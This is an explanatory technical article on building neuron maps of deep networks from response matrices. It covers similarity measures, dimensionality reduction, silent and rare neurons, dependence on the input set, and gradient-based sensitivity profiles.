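# Mapping neurons in deep networks by how they respond to inputs

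## Neurons, inputs and the table of responses

A neuron map plots each neuron in an artificial neural network as a point, with neurons that respond alike placed close together. To make one, a researcher shows the network a large collection of images, videos or texts, records how strongly every neuron responds to each, and uses an algorithm to arrange the neurons in two or three dimensions. Researchers look for groups of neurons with similar responses in these maps and follow those groups from one part of a network to the next. They also use the maps to compare artificial networks with animal brains, since neuroscientists make the same kind of map from recordings of living cells.

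Artificial networks suit this sort of study unusually well because an experimenter can record every neuron at once, for any input, and knows the strength of every connection. Nobody has that kind of access to a brain, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. Even with this access, the networks are not easy to understand. AlexNet, an image classifier that showed in 2012 what such networks could do, already had 60 million adjustable numbers, and many later networks are far larger. A neuron map is meant to give an overview of a network too large to study one number at a time.

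### Neurons, layers and channels

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. For incoming numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and bias $b$, it is

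$$\max\left(0,\; b + \sum_k w_k a_k\right).$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases little by little to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, so a neuron's activation depends only on the input.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer is the input, for instance the brightness values of an image's pixels. Each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input, and the last one gives the network's answer, often one number for each class of object. The layers in between are hidden layers, and a network with more than one of them is a deep network. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, describes a small example with 3,072 input values (an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours), four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and ten outputs for ten classes.

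In that network, every neuron in the first hidden layer receives the whole image. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small window of the image, and the network repeats the neuron, with the same weights, at other window positions. This repetition is called weight sharing, and the full set of copies is called a channel. Rauber and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, whose first layer has 32 channels with windows of three by three pixels in three colours. Each channel therefore needs only 27 weights and a bias, but it contains 1,024 neurons, one for each pixel of a 32 by 32 image. If the weights suit a vertical edge, each neuron in the channel has a high activation when its own window contains a vertical edge.

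Many papers call a channel a "feature map", and some use "neuron" for the whole channel. A map of a network's "neurons" may therefore have one point for each copy or a single point for all 1,024 copies.

### One table, two readings

Showing a network a set of inputs and writing down the activations produces a table, the response matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Take four photographs and four neurons, with invented activations:

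| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, daylight | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat, night | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Car, daylight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car, night | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Neurons A and B respond to cats in any light. C and D respond to night scenes, whatever is in them.

Each row of the table represents a photograph as a point with four coordinates, one per neuron. The distance between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The cat in daylight and the cat at night differ by 5 on neuron C and by 4 on neuron D, so they are √41 ≈ 6.4 apart. Every pair of photographs that differs in either animal or light, but not both, is 6.4 apart, and every pair that differs in both is 9.1 apart. The four photographs are therefore the corners of a square and do not form groups.

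To compare columns, we treat each neuron as a point with four coordinates, one per photograph. These four numbers are the neuron's response profile. Neurons A and B are 3.2 apart, C and D are 1.4 apart, and every other pair is at least 6 apart. The neurons therefore form two close pairs, while the photographs form a square when placed using the same sixteen numbers.

Neuroscientists have several names for the two readings. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, call the space whose points are inputs the "representation space" and the space whose points are neurons the "conditions space". (Their table has neurons in the rows, so its rows and columns are swapped compared with the table here.) Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity*, call the same spaces "population state space"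 and "selectivity space".

The readings answer different questions. Distances between rows show which inputs a layer keeps apart, and so what a later layer could read off from it. Distances between columns show how the responses are spread over the individual neurons. Knowing the first does not settle the second, as four other invented neurons make clear:

| Input | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
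| Cat, daylight | 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Cat, night | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Car, daylight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Car, night | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The distances between photographs have not changed. They are still 6.4 along the sides of the square and 9.1 along its diagonals. But the neurons no longer form two pairs. E responds to cats and F to night, while G responds to either and most strongly to both together. H responds most strongly to a cat in daylight and not at all to a car at night.

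Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that, in general, the responses of individual neurons determine all the distances between inputs, but many different sets of neurons can produce the same distances. This is because rotating or shifting the whole cloud of inputs changes every neuron's responses but leaves the distances the same. Researchers can therefore use the distances to compare a brain area with a computer model without first deciding which cell corresponds to which artificial neuron. However, the distances alone don't reveal how each neuron responds, which is what someone studying the neurons themselves needs to know.

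Trained networks can also arrange their inputs alike while arranging their neurons differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, 20 of them normally and 20 with an extra penalty that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both groups were about 98.5 percent accurate. Representational similarity analysis, a standard score for how similarly two networks arrange their inputs, gave 0.958 for the normal networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones, a difference well within chance. A score for the arrangement of the neurons, based on a type of neuron map called an encoding manifold, fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits, so the change affected performance. Because the penalty was meant to force the split,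 the experiment shows that the two arrangements can vary separately, but not how often they do so in ordinary training.

The two readings may constrain each other in some kinds of network. Langdon and Engel studied recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another. They proved that in a standard type, as the variation in the population's activity shrinks to n dimensions, the neurons fall into n functional types. Invented numbers like those for E to H don't have to follow this rule.

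### The Activation Atlas is a map of inputs

The activation atlas, a well-known picture of a network's inner workings, belongs to the first reading, though it is easy to mistake for a neuron map. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. For each photograph, they picked one position in a layer at random and recorded the activation of every channel there, which gave a row of perhaps 512 numbers. They used an algorithm called UMAP to place the million rows on a plane, with similar rows close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the rows in each cell, and generated a synthetic image for each cell that would produce roughly that average. The finished atlas shows fur, eyes, fruit, lettering and shorelines, with animal heads in one corner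 gradually changing to legs, then bare ground, then water.

Each tile in the atlas represents an average of rows, and every row contains the activations of the same channels, so a tile does not represent a single neuron. The atlas can look like a catalogue of neurons because researchers also use synthetic images of this kind to show what a single neuron responds to. A neuron map of that layer would have about 512 points, one per channel, each with a million coordinates.

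Carter and colleagues mapped the rows because, they argue, networks rarely use a neuron in isolation. They compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet and common combinations of neurons to words. By this analogy, a neuron map covers the letters, but someone who wants to know what English can express learns more from the words.

In the word-level map, one tile associated with great white sharks resembled the red stitching of a baseball, and pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". Ten patches found in this way, each tried on 1,000 images, switched the answer to the intended class about two times in five. According to its makers, the atlas does not show how individual neurons combine to produce each tile.

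### Flattening the table with principal component analysis

Each neuron has one coordinate per photograph, so two thousand photographs give it two thousand coordinates, too many to plot directly. Dimensionality reduction replaces these with two or three new coordinates while preserving, as far as possible, some feature of the original arrangement, such as the overall spread of the points or which points are neighbours. Some information is usually lost, and what is lost depends on the method.

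Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simple example. It finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, as measured by their variance (the average squared distance from their mean). This direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting each point's position along the first two components gives a flat picture.

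The calculation first subtracts from each coordinate its average over the points. It then computes the covariance matrix $C$, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Factoring this matrix as $C = Q\Lambda Q^{T}$ gives the components as the columns of $Q$ and the variance along each component on the diagonal of $\Lambda$. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) describe these steps in *The geometry of cognition* for the first reading, where the points are states of a brain area and the coordinates are its cells. For a neuron map, the points are the neurons and the coordinates are the inputs.

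In a PCA of neurons A to D, the first component accounts for 88 percent of the variance and is very nearly the response to the cat in daylight minus the response to the car at night. A is at 3.6 on this line, B at 2.8, D at −2.8 and C at −3.6, so A and B stay close together, as do C and D, when four coordinates are reduced to one. The result is a small neuron map. The main information it loses is that A's activations are higher than B's throughout.

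The direction of greatest variation need not be the most interesting one. Bayones and colleagues note that in recordings from monkeys that had to remember the frequency of a vibration, the leading component of prefrontal activity largely followed the passage of time within a trial, whichever frequency the animal was remembering.

### From tuning curves to neuron maps

Physiologists have long described neurons by their responses. In experiments begun in the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat edges at different angles while an electrode recorded the firing of single cells in its visual cortex. Many cells fired most at one preferred angle and progressively less as the edge turned away from it. A plot of firing against angle is called a tuning curve, and Kriegeskorte and Wei write that a bell shape described the curves of these cells well.

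An experimenter measuring a tuning curve must know in advance which property to vary. A column of the response matrix is a tuning curve over unordered inputs, such as a collection of photographs, so it works even when nobody has guessed what a neuron responds to. In 2016 Rauber and colleagues placed the neurons of an artificial network on a plane by the similarity of their columns, and to their knowledge they were the first to do so.

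Every neuron map depends on four choices, and the invented table is enough to see why each of them matters.

1. The inputs. Without the two night photographs, C would read 0 for every picture and D would read 1, and both would look like neurons that respond to nothing in particular. Rauber and colleagues used 2,000 test images.
2. The profile, meaning the numbers that describe each neuron. Theirs was the plain list of activations. Another option is to describe how each activation would change if the input changed slightly.
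3. The distance between profiles. A and B are 3.2 apart in the ordinary sense, but they rise and fall together perfectly, so a distance that depends only on correlation puts them at zero. The 2016 maps used a distance of that second kind.
4. The projection method, the algorithm that turns profiles or distances into positions on the page. PCA is one. Rauber and colleagues chose multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve the distances between all pairs of neurons. The choice can affect the conclusion as well as the look of the picture: Bayones and colleagues warn that a low-dimensional layout can make separate groups of neurons appear to be one continuous spread.

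## Describing a neuron by its responses and measuring similarity

The simplest response profile, a neuron's plain column of the response matrix, shows how strongly the neuron responded to each input, but not why. Suppose skis and snow appear only together in the input photographs. A neuron that responds to skis and a neuron that responds to snow will then have much the same profile.

Because full columns are long, researchers often summarise them. Every summary makes some neurons look alike whose full columns differ.

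### One number per image

Convolutional layers need a summary for another reason. Suppose a channel detects cat faces and each photograph in a set contains one cat. The copy of the neuron that covers the top left fires for some photographs, and the copy that covers the bottom right fires for others. The two never fire together, so their columns are negatively correlated even though their weights are identical. A map with one point per copy can therefore scatter the points for a single filter widely.

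The usual remedy is to give each channel one number per image, either the largest activation at any position or the average over all positions. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) mention both as common practice in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. The two numbers can differ greatly. If a channel with 1,024 positions has an activation of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere, its maximum is 10 and its average is about 0.01. If its activation is 1 everywhere, both are 1. The maximum suits a channel that responds to an object, which may be small and may be anywhere in the image, while the average suits a channel that responds to a texture.

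In *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, Lu and Perer (2022) trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, to tell suspicious patches of a mammogram from normal ones. They treated each of the m channels in the last convolutional layer as a neuron and recorded its maximum activation on each of n test images. They call the resulting m by n table a neuron embedding. They then used PCA to reduce the table to m by 2 and drew a scatter plot with one point per channel.

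A radiologist can draw around a feature on a patch. The program compares the drawn region with the area where each channel is most active, dividing their overlap by the total area they cover. If the result is above 0.2, the channel's point grows. The radiologist can then click on the enlarged points, look at the images that activate those channels most, and label several channels at once.

Taking the maximum discards where in the image a channel responded. A channel for eyes and a channel for mouths both reach a high maximum whenever a photograph contains a face, so their profiles nearly match. The drawn region restores position for one patch at a time, but the scatter plot contains no information about position. Lu and Perer acknowledge that they had not evaluated the system extensively, and they do not show that channels plotted near each other detect the same medical finding.

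Language models raise the same problem, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of image positions. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) describes each neuron with one number per prompt, its average absolute activation over all the tokens in the prompt. This saves memory but hides which token the neuron responded to and whether its activation was positive or negative.

### Class averages, tuning curves and time courses

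A shorter profile lists the neuron's average activation for each class of input, such as dogs or cars. It is useful for studying which classes a neuron helps to separate, but it hides variation within a class. A neuron that has an activation of 1 for every dog gets the same dog average as one that has an activation of 10 for a tenth of the dogs and 0 for the rest.

*ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool built at Facebook that shows such averages next to the responses to single inputs. Its example is a network that sorts questions into six classes by the kind of answer they need. The network mistakes many questions about numbers for requests for a description, since "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" begins like one. Even so, the averages for the six classes look clearly different from one another, which could suggest that the network is doing well. Neurons respond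 very differently to the questions it gets right and the ones it gets wrong, but the class average mixes the two.

An experimenter who controls the inputs can instead record a neuron's tuning curve, for example its response to each angle of a striped pattern called a grating. Researchers can then shift the curves so that their peaks line up, which groups neurons whose curves have the same shape even if they respond most strongly to different angles.

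If the grating moves, or the input is a video, the profile can record the neuron's response at each frame. A neuron with responses of 4, 0, 0, 0 over four frames has the same average as one with responses of 0, 0, 0, 4, so the average alone can't distinguish them. Profiles like these are easy to interpret but cover a narrow range of inputs, so researchers have also tested whether maps made with gratings still hold for natural scenes.

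All these profiles record a neuron's responses to unmodified inputs. A sensitivity profile, usually built from gradients, instead records how those responses change when the inputs change slightly.

### Which neuron is most like A?

Take four new invented neurons, again called A to D, and four inputs:

| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
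| 4 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

B is A multiplied by ten, C is A in reverse, and D matches A except on the last input. Which of them is most similar to A depends on the similarity measure.

The distance used for the photographs and neurons earlier is the Euclidean distance. For two profiles $a$ and $b$, it is

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}.$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two profiles, seen as arrows from the origin:

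$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ is the same calculation after subtracting each profile's mean, $\bar a$ or $\bar b$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

Both range from −1 to 1, and subtracting either from 1 gives a dissimilarity. Using $1 - \lvert r\rvert$ instead of $1 - r$ ignores the sign of the correlation.

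The last measure looks only at the inputs that activate each neuron most. If $T_k(a)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs with the highest activations, the overlap is

$$J_k(a,b) = \frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{|T_k(a) \cup T_k(b)|},$$

the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either. This ratio is known as the Jaccard index or intersection over union, and it is the one the breast-screening system applies to image regions.

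| Distance from A | to B | to C | to D | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 33.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 | D |
| 1 − cosine | 0 | 0.71 | 0.40 | B |
| $1 - r$ | 0 | 2 | 0.87 | B |
| $1 - \lvert r\rvert$ | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | B and C, tied |
| $1 - J_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | B |

Euclidean distance is the right choice for finding neurons with nearly equal outputs, where one could replace the other with no change to the next layer. D could replace A on three out of four inputs. B carries the same information as A but could not replace it on most of them.

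Correlation finds neurons that rise and fall together, whatever their level or range. Cosine similarity also ignores range but is affected by level, so it suits cases where zero has a definite meaning, such as "off". Ignoring the sign of the correlation is appropriate when testing whether a later layer could recover one neuron from the other by multiplying by a constant and adding a second constant. The later layer could recover A from B (divide B by 10) or from C (subtract C from 3), but not from D.

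The overlap of two neurons' top inputs shows whether someone who looked only at those inputs would describe the neurons in the same way. People often look at neurons this way, and it can mislead them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires for dogs and cats but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Its top images all show animals, so "animal" seems a perfect description, and the mistake is visible only in images that don't activate the neuron. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a method for labelling neurons automatically, also gives the labelling model images that resemble the top examples but barely activate the neuron. In tests, adding these images made the labels more specific.

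A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) proves that $1 - r$ violates this rule. For example, if three profiles lie in a plane at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees after their means are subtracted, the outer two are 1 apart, but the detour through the middle one is only 0.59, or 0.29 for each step before rounding. The square root $\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$ does obey the rule, as does $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which can be used when the sign of the correlation doesn't matter. Each ranks pairs of neurons in the same order as the simpler formula it replaces ($1-r$ or $1-|r|$), so the nearest neighbours stay the same. The change matters for algorithms that use the sizes of the distances or take shortcuts based on the triangle inequality.

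### Scale, level and sign

Activations often differ greatly in size between layers. A map of several layers based on Euclidean distance would place A and B far apart, and might mostly show which layer each neuron came from.

The scale of a ReLU neuron, which turns negative sums into zero, is arbitrary. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then leaves the network computing exactly what it did before. The network's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which scale training should produce, which is a good reason to ignore scale when comparing neurons across layers.

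Researchers can do this by choosing a suitable distance or by adjusting the profiles beforehand, and the two approaches are sometimes equivalent. If we subtract each profile's mean and then divide the result by its length, the squared Euclidean distance between two profiles becomes $2 - 2r$, where $r$ is their correlation, so Euclidean distance and correlation give the same neighbours. A milder adjustment is to divide all the activations in a layer by one common number, which puts the layers on a similar scale but keeps the differences between neurons within each layer.

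Normalising every neuron can amplify noise. A neuron with responses of 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 correlates perfectly with A. If those tiny values are noise, normalisation has scaled them up to the same size as A's responses.

The level, a constant added to every activation, can also distort a comparison. If 100 is added to every activation of A and C, they still move in opposite directions with a correlation of −1, but their cosine similarity rises from 0.29 to 0.9998.

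Oikarinen and colleagues showed the effect on a network trained to recognise birds, using neurons whose concepts were known. They matched neurons to concepts with various measures and scored how highly each measure ranked the correct matches, with 1 as a perfect score. Cosine similarity scored 0.90 and correlation 0.89. When they added 1 to every activation, the score for cosine similarity fell to 0.04 and the score for correlation didn't change. They recommend correlation, because the bias of the next layer can absorb a neuron's average activation. That argument is strong for hidden neurons in general, but the two measures nearly agree for neurons that are inactive most of the time, because their mean activation is close to zero.

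Whether to ignore sign depends partly on the type of neuron. According to *Prox* (2026), a type called SwiGLU has largely replaced older ones in language models. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, $u$ and $g$, and outputs

$$s = u \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(g), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

Reversing the sign of every weight in $u$ changes the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's output, and reversing the neuron's outgoing weights as well leaves the network's function unchanged. The neuron's sign is therefore as arbitrary as its scale, so $1 - \lvert r\rvert$ is the natural choice of distance.

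ReLU neurons lack this freedom because their output is never negative. If two ReLU neurons have exactly opposite weights and no bias, at most one of them is active on any input. When each neuron's weighted sum is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, their correlation is only −0.6. Ignoring the sign of the correlation places the pair fairly close together. This suits a researcher looking for neurons that measure the same quantity, but not one looking for neurons that respond to the same pictures.

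### Silent neurons and rare ones

A neuron that never fires on the input set has a column of zeros. Its correlation and cosine similarity with any other neuron are undefined, because both require dividing zero by zero. Euclidean distance is still defined, but it places all the silent neurons at the same point, where they form a cluster that shows only that none of them fired. The safest course is to leave them out of the map and report how many there were.

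Many neurons can stay inactive for every input in a set. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 percent of neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. Either these neurons could never fire, or they respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection. The second explanation becomes more likely when the input set is smaller. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that, of the neurons inactive for a given example in a test of factual knowledge, fewer than 10 percent were inactive for every example.

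"Never fires" also needs a definition, because a SwiGLU neuron's output is almost never exactly zero. The researcher has to choose a threshold. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a separate criterion for each type of neuron. For instance, the criterion is an output near zero for ReLU, but near 1 or −1, the limits of its range, for tanh. A tanh neuron stuck at 1 is as useless for a correlation as one stuck at 0, because neither output varies.

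The length of the recording also matters. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a unit as dead only if its activation stays below a threshold for 10,000 training steps, or at least ten million tokens. According to the paper, counts from a single batch of text often mislabel units that respond to something rare as dead.

Neurons that fire on only a few inputs are harder to map. Every measure gives them a position, but the position may mean little because it can depend on a single input. Suppose two neurons each fire on one photograph out of 1,000. Their correlation is 1 if they fire on the same photograph and −0.001 if they don't.

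Euclidean distance has the opposite fault. If each of the two neurons responds with 1 to its own photograph, they are only 1.4 apart, although they have nothing in common. Two neurons that respond with about 5 to every photograph and always differ by 0.1 are 3.2 apart. Neurons that respond little therefore cluster near the origin, and someone looking at the map could mistake them for neurons with a shared purpose.

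Counting the inputs on which two neurons agree would be even worse, because two neurons that rarely activate agree on almost every input just by both being inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this kind of failure by simulating a neuron that responded perfectly to a concept present in one input out of 10,000. They then added as many false labels as there were true ones, which should lower any sensible score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the share of inputs on which the neuron and labels agreed fell by 0.0001, correlation fell by 0.15 and intersection over union fell by 0.5. Spearman correlation, which replaces activations with their ranks, also did poorly, because the many inputs that do not activate the neuron dominate the ranking.

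Intersection over union copes with silence by ignoring the inputs for which neither neuron fires, but few inputs may then be left. Yan and colleagues give a bound for the error when one side is a neuron and the other a concept, and the same reasoning works for two neurons that each count as either on or off. With 95 percent confidence, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs on which at least one of the two is on. For $m = 2{,}000$ this is 0.03. For $m = 20$ it is 0.30, nearly a third of the whole scale, even if the input set contains a million images.

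### The same neuron on different inputs

Similarity between two neurons depends on the input set, and neurons that look the same on one set can differ on another. A and D, for example, differ only on the fourth input. Without it, both would have responses 0, 1, 2, and every measure in the table would put them at distance zero. The mix of inputs also matters, because every formula except the overlap of top inputs adds up contributions from all the inputs. If half the photographs show dogs, half the terms in each sum concern dogs.

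In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, one for each neuron of its final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences through it, taken from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia passages, and online novels. Then they read the ten sentences that activated each neuron most.

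On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each collection alone would have supported a confident label, but the three labels are unrelated.

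To see whether this was typical, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons, against 14 percent of the random ones. But the patterns changed with the collection, and each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions, meaning random weighted mixtures of all the neurons, produced patterns about as often as single neurons did.

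Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The collections occupy different regions of BERT's space of sentences, so the furthest sentences in a given direction come from a different neighbourhood each time.
- Sentences in the same neighbourhood tend to resemble each other anyway, whether or not the neuron has anything to do with the resemblance.
- People find patterns too easily. The annotators differed widely in how many they saw.

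Some meanings carried over between collections. In 1.9 percent of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections. Within a single collection, between 23 and 30 percent of pairs showed such a trend, so most of the trends found in one collection did not appear in all four.

The study examined the sentences that activate each neuron most strongly, so it is most relevant to measuring similarity by the overlap of top inputs. It did not measure distances between neurons, and the apparent meanings of two neurons could in principle change together from one collection to another, leaving them neighbours. It does undermine the practice of naming a neuron, or a region of a map, after examples from a single collection.

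Image classifiers have the same weakness. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same automatic method to label 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, each time with a different set of labelled photographs. Sixty of the neurons got very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with one set and "horse" with the other. Part of the reason is that the sets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of the photographs in one set and 0.5 percent in the other. The researchers recommend using inputs similar to those the network was trained on.

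Another precaution is to draw examples from several sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a text collection with many parts and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. This makes a consistent pattern more convincing, though the neuron could still respond differently to kinds of text that the collection lacks.

Even resampling a single input set can change a neuron's label. In 2025, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new sets at random from one set of images, each the same size as the original, with some images repeated and others left out. They labelled the neurons afresh for each new set. On average, a neuron's most frequent label came up in between 28 and 91 percent of the draws, depending on the network and the labelling method. Some of the changes may be between near-synonyms, which would make the labels look less stable than they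 are. But resampling the same images is a much smaller change than going from Quora to novels.

The procedure takes little extra computation because the network processes each image only once. In one test, 100 draws added about 30 percent to the running time. Anyone making a neuron map could apply the same procedure to the rows of the response matrix to see which neurons remain neighbours.

Random draws from the set cannot show what happens on inputs it lacks. *Position* (2026) argues that an explanation of a network should predict how the network behaves when researchers change the inputs in a controlled way, not just on the kind of data that suggested the explanation.

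Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran such a test on the units of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations using a larger number of units, few of them active at once. These units, called features, have response profiles just as neurons do. Karne used Serbian because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing the words. The test set had 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian.

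The features did follow meaning to some extent. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase activated sets of features whose overlap, measured by the same ratio as $J_k$, averaged 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne then took features that fired for both the English and the Russian version and whose automatic labels described a topic or a meaning. These features failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English rewording. That figure probably overstates the gap, since Karne had selected the features for firing on English and Russian. The comparison between alphabets does not have this problem, and the features still failed to fire on Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin text. Two features with identical profiles on English text could differ in this way, and a map made from English alone would show them as a single point.

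## Responding to an input and being sensitive to a change in it

"This neuron is sensitive to snow" can mean that the neuron has a high activation on pictures of snow, or that its activation would change if someone added snow to a picture or removed it. These properties differ as the height of a hillside differs from its slope. If $a(x)$ is a neuron's activation on input $x$, the response is $a(x)$ and the sensitivity is the gradient, $\partial a/\partial x$.

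The gradient has one entry for every number in the input, so for a 32 by 32 colour image it has 3,072. Each entry is the rate at which the activation changes when that one number changes and the rest stay fixed. For a small change $\Delta x$,

$$a(x+\Delta x) \approx a(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}\,\Delta x_j.$$

If a neuron with two inputs has the gradient (2, 0), raising the first input by 0.1 raises the activation by about 0.2, and a small change to the second has almost no effect.

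### The Jacobian

Stacking the gradients of all the neurons in a layer gives a table called the Jacobian, $J(x)$, with one row per neuron and one column per number in the input. Each image has its own Jacobian, because a neuron's gradient generally differs from one image to the next.

In a ReLU network, the gradient of a neuron with respect to the input is easy to compute because it is the sum of the products of weights along the paths that are switched on. For example, let $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - 1)$ be two neurons in one layer, and let $a = \max(0, 2h_1 + 3h_2)$ be a neuron in the next. On the input (1, 2), both earlier neurons are on, and the gradient of $a$ is (2, 3). On the input (1, 0), $h_2$ is off, so the path through it contributes nothing and the gradient is (2, 0).

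Physiologists use a related idea, the receptive field, to describe how each part of a stimulus affects a cell. *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* (2018) equates a neuron's receptive field with its row of the Jacobian. If a neuron only adds up weighted inputs, this row is its list of weights. Otherwise, the receptive field changes with the stimulus. *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* applies this to hearing. It fits a convolutional network to brain responses to speech and computes a new receptive field for each instance of the sound.

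A neuron's gradients over a whole input set make up its sensitivity profile. With 2,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, the profile has about six million entries, compared with 2,000 for the response profile. There is usually no need to store them all, because comparing two neurons only takes a running total. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, score neurons $i$ and $j$ over $K$ inputs as

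$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla a_i(x_k)\cdot \nabla a_j(x_k)\right|,$$

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$ puts the score between 0 and 1, so it can be turned into a distance for a map in the same way as a correlation.

Lange and colleagues used the score to sort neurons into groups. In small, fully connected networks, these groups usually agreed well with groups based on the covariance of the neurons' activations. Grouping neurons by response therefore often gives similar results to grouping them by sensitivity, but the results can differ.

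### Two counterexamples

The ski neuron and the snow neuron from the earlier example can be written as $\max(0, x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the amount of ski in a photograph and $x_2$ the amount of snow. If every test photograph contains equal amounts of both, for instance (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the two neurons have identical response profiles. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1) on every photograph, so the dot product of the gradients is 0 and a map based on them would treat the neurons as unrelated. The neurons do differ, since a photograph with the values (3, 0) would activate only the ski neuron.

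The gradients show this difference only because they cover changes that never occur in the input set. All the test photographs lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and a step along that line raises both activations equally. If the network will never receive an image of skis without snow, the difference has no practical effect. A sensitivity profile therefore depends on both the inputs and the changes the researcher considers.

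In the other counterexample, the responses differ and the gradients don't help. Suppose an earlier layer computes a score $s$ that is near 1 for cats and near −1 for dogs, and two neurons turn it into steep thresholds:

$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50s}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{1+e^{50s}}.$$

On a typical cat, C is 1 and D is 0 to twenty decimal places. On a typical dog the values are swapped, so the correlation between C and D is −1. The slope of C with respect to $s$ is $50\,C(1-C)$, which is 12.5 at the boundary, where $s = 0$, but only 0.002 at $s = 0.2$ and about $10^{-20}$ on a typical cat or dog. D has the same slopes with the opposite sign.

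Unless some image falls near the boundary, both sensitivity profiles are practically all zeros. Euclidean distance would put the two neurons at the same point, as it does with silent neurons. Normalising the gradients would in theory show that the neurons are exact opposites, but the gradients would be so small that rounding could turn them into zero.

### Shared sensitivity without shared responses

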